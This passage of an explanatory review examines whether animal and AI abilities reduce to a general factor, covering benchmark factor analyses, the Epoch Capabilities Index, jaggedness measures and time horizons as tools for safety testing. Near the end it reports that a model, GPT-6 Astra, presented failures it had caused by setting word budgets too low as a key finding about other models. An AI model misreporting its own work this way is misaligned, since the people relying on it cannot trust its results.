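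Studies of single species are also usually small. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) addressed this by pooling 555 correlations between pairs of tasks. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they considered relatively weak support for general intelligence. At that level, one score accounts for only about 3% of the variation in another. Poirier and colleagues also argue that reducing many tests to a few factors can hide patterns that analysing the tests separately would reveal.

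Defenders of *g* draw a different conclusion from much the same evidence. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2024) cites a reanalysis and extension of these data that found a general factor accounting for 30% of the variance across 12 kinds of animal: four mammals, seven birds and the guppy. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a weak average correlation and a factor of this size can describe the same scores. By the formula above, if six tests all correlate with each other at 0.185, the first component accounts for 32% of the variance, though the exact figure depends on the method and the number of tests.

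Random error lowers the correlation between two tests, so the true relationship could also be stronger than the observed one. If each test had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variation in its scores was stable and the rest was chance, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of about 0.46. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a 2019 study of pheasants, even near-copies of one task mostly correlated weakly, which suggests that random error is a problem in practice. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a larger review from 2018, found consistent differences between individuals in a range of species, so the scores are not all chance. But researchers can't attribute every low correlation to random error without measuring how reliable their tests are.

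A few studies have looked at individuals and species together, and they are the least favourable to a general factor. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici and colleagues, 2012) analysed the scores of 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found neither *g* nor *G*. Burkart and colleagues reply that seven species are too few to reveal *G*, especially when several are close relatives, and that individual animals' scores are noisier than species averages. These objections are fair, so the study gives little evidence either way.

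Burkart and colleagues' review drew 28 commentaries, which disagree about basic points, including whether *g* and *G* measure the same thing and whether animals have either. The evidence for *G* among primates currently looks stronger than the evidence for *g* in most species, but support for *g* is still growing. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report a general factor in pigeons, which researchers can compare with primates on similar tasks.

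Finding a clear general factor doesn't show what causes it. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found one in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further tests show what it measures. Abilities could all correlate positively because they share one underlying capacity, or because separate abilities help each other to develop. Burkart and colleagues discuss a model of the second kind for people, in which the abilities start out independent in childhood.

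### Fair tests for different bodies

Comparing species fairly is hardest when their bodies differ. Deaner and colleagues could defend their comparison because most primates rely heavily on vision and are good with their hands, so the same procedures should suit most of them. This defence is imperfect even for primates, and it gets weaker for species less closely related to them.

Barton and Barrett describe an experiment with sleight-of-hand tricks on three primate species. How well the animals predicted the outcome depended on how far their own thumbs could oppose their fingers. Their own hand movements seem to have shaped what they expected to see. Human infants' test performance can also depend on their bodies. In the test where an object moves from one hiding place to another, a baby who fails while sitting can pass when standing or when wearing weights on its arms at the right moment.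 Neither change should matter if the test measured only the baby's mental idea of the object.

Macphail hoped to subtract the effects of animals' bodies and senses and compare what was left. Barton and Barrett think nothing well defined would be left, because thinking and acting evolved together. They are equally doubtful that all species share a general factor. Their examples show that some tests can't separate thinking from acting, but perhaps not that every test must fail. The separation is also unnecessary for some purposes, such as finding out whether an animal can get food out of a tube, which depends partly on its hands.

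Finding no difference between species can be as hard to interpret as finding one. Eduardo Mercado's *Where Is the Cognizing in Comparative Cognition?* discusses a survey in which dogs performed about as well as wolves, cats, horses and dolphins. Mercado suspects that the measures are too crude to detect a difference, though the animals might really be alike. Dolphins can keep up an echo-based recognition task for more than two weeks with almost no errors. Tests built around human skills would have missed this ability, and so would a general factor computed from them.

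### What carries over to AI

The animal evidence shows that uneven minds are possible, but not how uneven AI models are, because unevenness in models has other causes. Nutcrackers and scrub jays adapted to different winters and food supplies. AI developers train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods and for many of the same jobs, so models probably resemble one another more than species do.

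But models that resemble one another can each be very uneven. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population, not how general any one member of it is. Suppose every model scored exactly 60 points lower on judging photographs than on mathematics. The two scores would correlate perfectly, and a single factor would explain all the variation, despite the large gap within each model. So a safety tester could infer from a strong general factor among AI models that they rank in a similar order on each test, but not that any model's weakest skill is close to its strongest.

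AI could be even more uneven than animals. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and reproduce, so natural selection keeps many of its abilities above a minimum level. A chess program can be useful even if it is bad at everything else. A developer can also improve one ability by training on it directly, as with the small model that learned only the 15-puzzle, whereas evolution usually takes many generations, and the animals have to survive in the meantime.

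The statistical lessons from animal research apply to AI models better than the biological ones do. Burkart and colleagues note that a sample ranging from lemurs to great apes should produce a larger general factor than a sample of closely related species. Similarly, comparing very weak and very strong AI models together will tend to produce a larger factor than comparing only the leading models, even though the differences between leading models may matter most for a threshold. Shared ancestry also matters, because several models built from the same base are not independent evidence that abilities are correlated.

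The distinction between *g* and *G* has no exact counterpart among AI models, because copies of a model are identical, unlike individual chimpanzees. Successive versions from one developer are perhaps the closest equivalent to a species. Even if all their scores rise together as the developer adds data and computing power, a rival's model with the same average score may still have different strengths.

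Animals can also have abilities that ordinary observation misses. Reader and colleagues point to rooks, which use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, so a count based only on reports from the wild would have put their tool use at zero. An AI model's record in everyday use could mislead a tester in the same way if no user has yet given it the dangerous task or the equipment to carry it out.

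## How many benchmark scores become one number

Researchers who study AI models have one advantage over those who study animals, because hundreds of models have been tested on the same standard tests, called *benchmarks*, and the scores are public. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and several groups have searched it for a general factor.

### Principal component analysis

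Some of these groups use principal component analysis, the usual method in research on animals. They first convert each score to the number of standard deviations it is above or below that benchmark's average. The first component is the weighted sum of these converted scores that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and each later component is chosen in the same way, uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

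If there are only two tests and their scores correlate at 0.6, the first component weights them equally, so it measures how well a model did overall. It captures 80% of the variation. The second component is the difference between the two scores, so it measures how much better a model did on one test than on the other, compared with the average model. It captures the other 20%.

Even in a table of random numbers, some weighted total will explain more of the variation than the others. Analysts therefore often run the same procedure on random tables of the same shape and keep only the components that explain more variation than their random counterparts. Many other studies use factor analysis, a similar method that first sets aside the variation specific to each test. The percentages from the two methods have similar meanings but are not strictly comparable.

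### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and the real one is mostly empty. Developers stop running a benchmark once every model scores near 100% on it, and few people go back to run new benchmarks on old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. To compare models that had never taken the same tests, they fitted a formula to the scores they had:

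score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

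The Epoch Capabilities Index reports *C* for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a difficulty *D* of 145.4 and a slope α of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. For a model with an index of 150, α(*C* − *D*) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, and σ(0.966) is about 0.72, so the model should score about 72%. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score about 59% on it.

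Epoch AI estimates *C*, *D* and α together by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula makes the single-scale assumption, which Ho and colleagues admit is "of course not the case". They chose it for simplicity and then tested how well it worked. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

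That is good for such a simple formula, but its predictions can still be far off. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists index values beside actual scores for models up to late 2025. Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (at its basic setting) both have an index of 138.07. On a mock version of a school mathematics competition, Grok scored 56% and Claude 36%. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, they scored 4% and 5%.

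### Evidence for one factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. The models' scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% usually found in people.

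The difference arises partly because models are easier to test precisely. They don't get tired, and half the tests had at least 300 questions. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. The choice of tests probably mattered too, because nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and none tested spatial ability.

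Later work with other benchmarks found similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first component of another large dataset accounted for almost 70% of the variance, though two further components were also larger than chance would produce.

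Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two tests place the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

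### Evidence for more than one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Models that had been through instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow instructions, tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. If the tuning caused both differences, a single change to a model can improve one ability while weakening another. The study was small, its language models date from 2020 to early 2023, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual measures.

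Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds a second component in the data behind the Epoch index. The first component captures about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights. Models score high on the second if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised Anthropic's Claude models from the second component's weights. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

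This "Claudiness" was barely larger than a component from random data. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude models beat its predictions on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Both analyses draw on Epoch's collection of scores, so they aren't independent evidence.

Creative work may also need its own factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance among 83 models across six creative domains. The factor still explained 76.8% after differences in abstract reasoning were removed. So a strong factor within one family of tests can be largely separate from the factor in another.

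*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A general factor plus an additional factor for each benchmark predicted answers held back from the analysis better than a general factor alone.

Krakauer (2026) asked in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* whether the general factor is weakening. Across four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering.

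The drop fits the idea that models are starting to specialise, but the later figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the samples are too small to confirm a second factor. When the analysis added models one by one in order of release, without dropping the old ones, the first component stayed above 90%.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, and the average was −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic, not evidence of hidden trade-offs. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. If *k* equally variable scores always add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/(*k* − 1), which for five benchmarks is −0.25. Random noise would therefore have produced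 nearly the same average. The individual correlations are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe similar data. The average correlation between Burnell's 27 tasks was 0.56. If every pair of tasks had correlated at that level, a first component would have captured (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or about 58%, of the variance, which is close to the results of the one-factor studies. Burnell and colleagues instead used rotation, the step that made the general factor disappear in chimpanzees. Rotation divides the shared variation among several factors, which can then correlate with each other. In this study, the correlations between factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

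The choice of benchmarks matters more, because a study can find only the differences that its tests measure, and text-based exams will tend to give one large factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models picture puzzles from a classic intelligence test. Scores on these correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but the result suggests that the 75% factor may not extend to abilities outside the ten benchmarks that produced it.

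The choice of models can make otherwise uncorrelated tests correlate. For example, a pool might contain equal numbers of old models, which average 20 on each of two tests, and new models, which average 80. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Each generation's average is 30 points from the overall average of 50, which adds 30², or 900, to the variance of each test, on top of the 100 from differences within a generation. Because the difference between generations shifts both scores in the same direction, the covariance of the two tests is also 900, and their correlation is 900/1,000, or 0.9.

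Epoch AI warns that the wide range of models it compares may inflate its correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Krakauer estimated the size of this effect by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. On five benchmarks, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

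Size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in leaderboard scores is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Near-copies also distort the result. Many of the models that Hardy and colleagues studied were adjusted or merged versions of a few originals, so the family with the most copies influenced the result most.

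Analysts should remove the effects of release date and model size for some questions but not others. If larger models are better at nearly everything, a developer can use that pattern to predict how the next, larger model will do. But someone who wants to know whether two leading models released in the same month have the same strengths should look at the correlations between benchmark scores among that month's models, which are probably much weaker.

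None of these studies shows why one component is so large. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance everywhere, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, many unrelated abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each.

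Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, though such training could carry over to other tasks. The difference matters for safety because, in the contingent world, a developer or customer with enough of the right data could raise a dangerous ability without raising the model's other abilities.

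### A spike that every model shares

Even with a perfect general factor, one number would not be a safe guide to every domain. Every model could still be much better at one ability than another, as in the earlier example of photographs and mathematics. This is because a correlation depends only on how far each model's score is from each test's average. If every model gains 30 points on one test, the average also rises by 30, so the correlation and the share of variance that a factor explains stay the same.

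Suppose three models average 40, 50 and 60 on general benchmarks, and each gets the same score in planning biology experiments as on the general benchmarks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and the best model is 20 points below a biology threshold of 80. Now suppose something in their training had raised all three biology scores by 30 points, to 70, 80 and 90. The correlation is still perfect, but all three models now have a large spike in biology relative to their other abilities, and two have reached the threshold.

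The shared difference need not be constant. Rank correlations, like the ones Epoch AI reports, depend only on the order of the models on each test, so a spike could be small for weak models and very large for strong ones without affecting these correlations.

The index formula hides a shared spike in another way. Suppose that α(*C* − *D*) rises by the same amount, *s*, for every model on one benchmark. Since α(*C* − *D*) + *s* equals α(*C* − (*D* − *s*/α)), the fit can account for the whole rise by lowering that benchmark's difficulty by *s*/α. On ARC-AGI, with its slope of 0.21, a rise of 2.1 would lower the difficulty from 145.4 to 135.4. The benchmark would appear easier and no model's index would change, even though all the models had become better at it.

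Separate indexes for each domain only partly solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Each uses the same two anchor models as the general index, which forces it to rise at the same overall pace. A domain index can show that one company's models have become unusually good at mathematics, or that performance has jumped suddenly. But if every company's models improved faster in cybersecurity than in other domains for years, the cybersecurity index's long-term trend would not show it.

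The ADeLe Team, which developed a way to rate tasks by how much of each of 18 abilities they demand, makes a similar point about factor analysis. If most models of a generation have an ability, or most lack it, that ability explains little of the variation between them, so the analysis won't extract it as a factor. The team also writes that believing models have only one to three underlying capabilities is inconsistent with believing they are jagged. This seems wrong if those capabilities are factors of the kind these studies report. The team's own point about shared abilities implies that such factors don't measure unevenness within a model.

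A strength that models share becomes visible when the data include test-takers who lack it. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds scores from humans, ranging from average people to committees of experts, to the models' scores. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't fit both patterns, so the lab fitted four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

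On scientific knowledge, the best models scored above every human group, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but were still behind experts. The scientific knowledge benchmarks include WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge. Experts scored 43% on its chemistry questions and 61% on biology, while the best models scored 81% and 88%. Every model since 2023 was ahead of people on the scientific knowledge scale, so a study of models alone would not have shown how unusual their knowledge is.

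These results are less certain than the numbers make them look. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. To get a single set of scales, it had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The questions also test broad recall rather than the ability to do the laboratory work.

A developer who has tested earlier models directly in the dangerous domain can allow for a shared spike, because it shows up in those models' average score there. This is harder when nobody has tested the domain directly or when the spike is new. If a training method spreads through the whole industry within a year and mainly improves one ability, a forecast of that ability based on last year's models will be too low for all of this year's models.

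### How far one model can stray

Individual models can also depart from the pattern, and the share of variance that the factor explains gives a rough idea of how often. Suppose the factor explains 75% of the variance in a domain's scores, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 across all models. The unexplained 25% then has a standard deviation of √0.25, or 0.5, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

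Suppose a model's general ability predicts a score 1 standard deviation below the threshold in some domain. To reach the threshold, the model has to beat that prediction by 1 standard deviation of the scores, which equals 2 standard deviations of the leftovers (the differences between actual and predicted scores). If the leftovers follow a normal distribution, this happens 2.3% of the time.

A developer usually has to worry about several domains. With ten of them, all expected to lie 1 standard deviation below their thresholds and all independent once general ability is known, the chance that none reaches its threshold is 0.977¹⁰, or about 79%. At least one is over about 21% of the time. The answer depends heavily on how strong the factor is:

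| Variance explained | Leftover standard deviation | One domain over | At least one of ten over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.71 | 7.9% | 56% |
| 66% | 0.58 | 4.3% | 36% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the published percentages lie within this range, so the disagreement between studies matters in practice. At 90%, a low general score would be fairly good evidence that all ten domains are below their thresholds, but at 66% that conclusion would be wrong more than a third of the time.

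The calculation's simplifications bias its results in different directions. Some of the leftover variation is test error, so true abilities deviate from the general score's prediction less than test scores do. Dangerous domains also overlap. A model that is better at chemistry than its general score implies is probably better at biology too, which makes it less likely that at least one domain is over its threshold and more likely that several are.

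However, the percentages are averages over tests, and a particular domain may follow the general factor much less closely. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the weakest correlation between a test and the factor was 0.64, so the factor explained only 41% of that test's variance. The part of a model's score that the factor doesn't explain may also be extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts, especially if a developer trains the model for one purpose.

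The table also assumes that the expected score is right. Suppose a shared spike had raised every model by 1 standard deviation in one domain without the tester knowing. The true expected score would then be at the threshold, and half of such models would be over it, even with a factor that explained 90% of the variance.

### What an index can still do

Some critics doubt that any current scale of AI ability has meaningful intervals. Measuring how fast models are improving requires a unit that stays the same size across the scale, as a degree does on a thermometer. Epoch AI calls its index linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

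The critics reply that this evenness comes from the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% equals one unit on the logistic curve, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but put different distances between the same models. The choice of measure can also change the apparent shape of progress. When the index was launched in 2025, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Linear progress on the index is therefore exponential in hours, and the data don't establish either scale as the correct one.

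This objection seems right, and it also affects the leftover calculation, because stretching a scale changes which scores are a standard deviation apart. It matters less for statements about order, because a model that is above another model or a threshold stays above it however the scale stretches. The order can still change, though, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new scores come in, which can slightly shift a model's value even when its own results haven't changed.

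An index lets us compare models that have no tests in common, and it predicts some things better than a single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%.

The combined score may also give early warning that progress is speeding up. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect within two to three months that the pace had doubled. Real data would probably be messier, since the simulated pace changed abruptly and only once.

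The formula can also help testers find spikes, because it predicts a score for each benchmark. If a model with an index of 150 scored 95% on ARC-AGI instead of the predicted 72%, testers would have reason to investigate. This works only if the spike sets the model apart from others and someone has run a test in the right domain. Without such a test, the index may not show the spike. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can get low index scores even when they are very capable in their own field.

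## Measuring how uneven AI models are

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so measuring the unevenness within one model takes a different method. Raw scores don't measure it reliably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88% on a mathematics contest and 41% on a set of visual puzzles, but the contest may have been easier. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes measuring how far a model is from typical human performance on each task, and then how much that distance varies between tasks.

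### The jaggedness index

The method starts with a list of abilities. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, needs only ten to twenty entries, but it may leave out skills that people don't have. A list of practical skills, such as coding or writing, is easier to relate to a job but hard to keep short. One US government database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A third kind of list would cover the tasks people use models for. It would suit economists better than safety testers, since a new ability would appear on it only after people had started using that ability.

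The next step is to find the average score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, of a group of people on each task. The group can be ordinary adults or experts. A model that scores *x* is then *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ standard deviations above the human average. Morris and colleagues clip extreme values, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Otherwise a single task that people can barely do could swamp all the others. The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

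*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

Here *N* is the number of abilities and *z̄* is the average of the clipped values. *J* is 0 if the model is above people by the same amount on every ability, or below them by the same amount on every ability, and it can't exceed 3.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. AIME is a 15-question contest for strong high-school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of ARC-AGI puzzles.

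| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| **Average *z*** | | | | **0.49** | | **1.38** |
| **Jaggedness index** | | | | **1.50** | | **0.91** |

With only two abilities, *J* is half the distance between the two values of *z*. That distance is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, so *J* falls from 1.50 to 0.91. By this measure, the newer version is smoother. But Morris and colleagues chose the two tests only to illustrate the method and left measuring real models to later research, so the example is only weak evidence about Gemini.

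*J* depends heavily on the human baseline. The AIME baseline comes from people who are unusually good at mathematics, while the ARC-AGI baseline comes from a more ordinary group. Most adults would get very few AIME questions right, so compared with them both Gemini models would probably reach the cap of 3. *J* would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

The tests also have different ceilings. A perfect AIME score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, while a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is only 1.57 above it. A model that got every question right on both tests would therefore have a *J* of 0.47 and count as somewhat jagged, even though it could not improve on either test.

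### What the index misses in a safety test

Gemini's index fell while both of its abilities rose, so a smoother profile doesn't show that a model is safer. *J* can fall because a spike shrank or because the weaker abilities caught up with it, and it can rise because a spike grew or because a weak ability got worse. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in *J* could be an early sign of safety problems, but they also think a smoother model may be better at carrying out complex plans. Since either a rise or a fall could mean greater risk, it makes little sense to set a safety threshold on *J* itself.

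*J* also doesn't show which ability stands out, or whether it is a strength or a weakness. Suppose a model matches the human average on four abilities and is 3 standard deviations above it at planning biology experiments. Its *J* is 1.2. It would also be 1.2 if the strength were in writing limericks instead, or if the model were 3 standard deviations *below* average at planning biology experiments.

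Clipping hides how far a spike goes. If this model's biology value rose from 3 to 10, its index would stay at 1.2 with clipping but reach 4 without it. Morris and colleagues say the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. That would make the ceiling easier to interpret, but it would hide just as much. They also mention a method based on the median absolute deviation, which extreme values hardly affect. That is usually an advantage in statistics, but safety testers need to detect extreme values. If they used this method to measure the spread here, they would get zero, because four of the five abilities are exactly at the median.

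*J* also depends on how many abilities are on the list. With the same biology spike and nineteen other abilities at the human average, *J* drops from 1.2 to 0.65. A developer could therefore make a model look less uneven by adding tasks at which it is about average.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the whole profile, unclipped. Morris and colleagues also want developers to publish profiles, and they acknowledge that reducing a profile to a single number loses detail. The index might still be useful in research, for example to check whether a training method makes models more uneven.

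### Three other ways to measure a profile

The ADeLe Team starts from the tasks instead of the test-takers. A written rubric for each of its 18 abilities defines levels of demand, and a question might be rated as needing a lot of chemistry but very little reasoning. The team then plots how a model's success rate changes as the demand on each ability rises, and these curves make up the model's profile. Because the rubrics fix the scale, the method needs no human baseline and would still show a strength that every model shares.

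Matching a model's profile to the demands of a new question gives a prediction of whether the model will succeed. The team tested these predictions on 15 models by pairing questions a model got right with questions it got wrong, then checking how often the method gave a higher chance of success to the question the model got right. Guessing would do so for half the pairs. On kinds of task that the team had held back, the method did so for a share of pairs that ranged from 73% for a very small Llama model to 85% for GPT-4o. That is accurate enough to help choose a model for a job, but not to certify that a model will fail at something dangerous.

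The same ratings raise doubts about any profile built from existing benchmarks. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to test with the abilities their questions demand. The best match was 40%, and nine scored zero. So a benchmark labelled "reasoning" may be a poor source for a profile's reasoning score. ADeLe is itself dated, however. Its first version is from March 2025, and the 15 models it covers go no further than OpenAI's o1. The team calls for newer versions.

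The four-axis index of September 2026, which fits people and models on the same scales, is more current but less stable. The best models had passed average people on abstract puzzles in six of its ten runs, but not in the other four. Its scale for older question-answering tests shows people ahead, but nobody has given those tests to the current leading models, so their apparent weakness may just reflect missing data. The formula also adds the four abilities together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Its builders tried a version in which a benchmark needs all the abilities at once, but the fit failed to converge. The additive formula is a limitation for safety, since knowing a lot of chemistry doesn't obviously make up for losing track of a long procedure.

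METR's time horizons, which here mean the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, have the most intuitive unit. They come from a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), each doubling of task length typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would therefore succeed at about 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute ones.

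METR applied this measure to nine benchmarks and found that the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and software. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, computer use lags by about two years. Some of this lag may have had little to do with intelligence. The OSWorld paper, which introduced the main test of computer use, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

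These gaps are approximate. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and had to assume the same slope as for software. The method also fails where longer tasks aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which mostly reflects how little video length affects difficulty. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison. It also left out tests of dangerous capabilities, which it listed as future work.

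Even a time horizon for one domain averages over uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on mostly software tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a tester who knows that a dangerous task would take an expert two hours still can't tell whether GPT-5 would succeed at it always, sometimes, or never. The strongest models are also hard to measure this way. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its set of tasks can't produce reliable measurements above 16 hours.

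### The leading models in late 2026

No group has published a full profile of the newest models by any of these methods, but separate tests give a rough one. The models are strongest in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra helped solve long-open mathematical problems and then scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic's Fable line produced the Jacobian counterexample, and Fable 5.2 has since solved two open problems in theoretical physics (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

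AI models' scores on freelance work are near the bottom of the range. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real paid projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 2.5% when the benchmark came out and 15.8% for Fable 5. That is still far below 98%, but progress has been fast and later models may well do better.

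When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, the results fell somewhere in between. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standard it sets for employees, with 100% meaning that it could hand the task over to the model. The top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

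The models' mistakes were surprising given how good they are at mathematics. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable put far too much into its chart, even though it had many examples of Epoch's house style for graphics. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. Fable had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

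Fable 5.2 finished the November round 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Hong reports that none of the six models met the standard on any task. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's index score as a record 174. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it on the index, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra gained about eight points over GPT-6 Astra on the index but nothing on Epoch's own work, where both averaged 65%.

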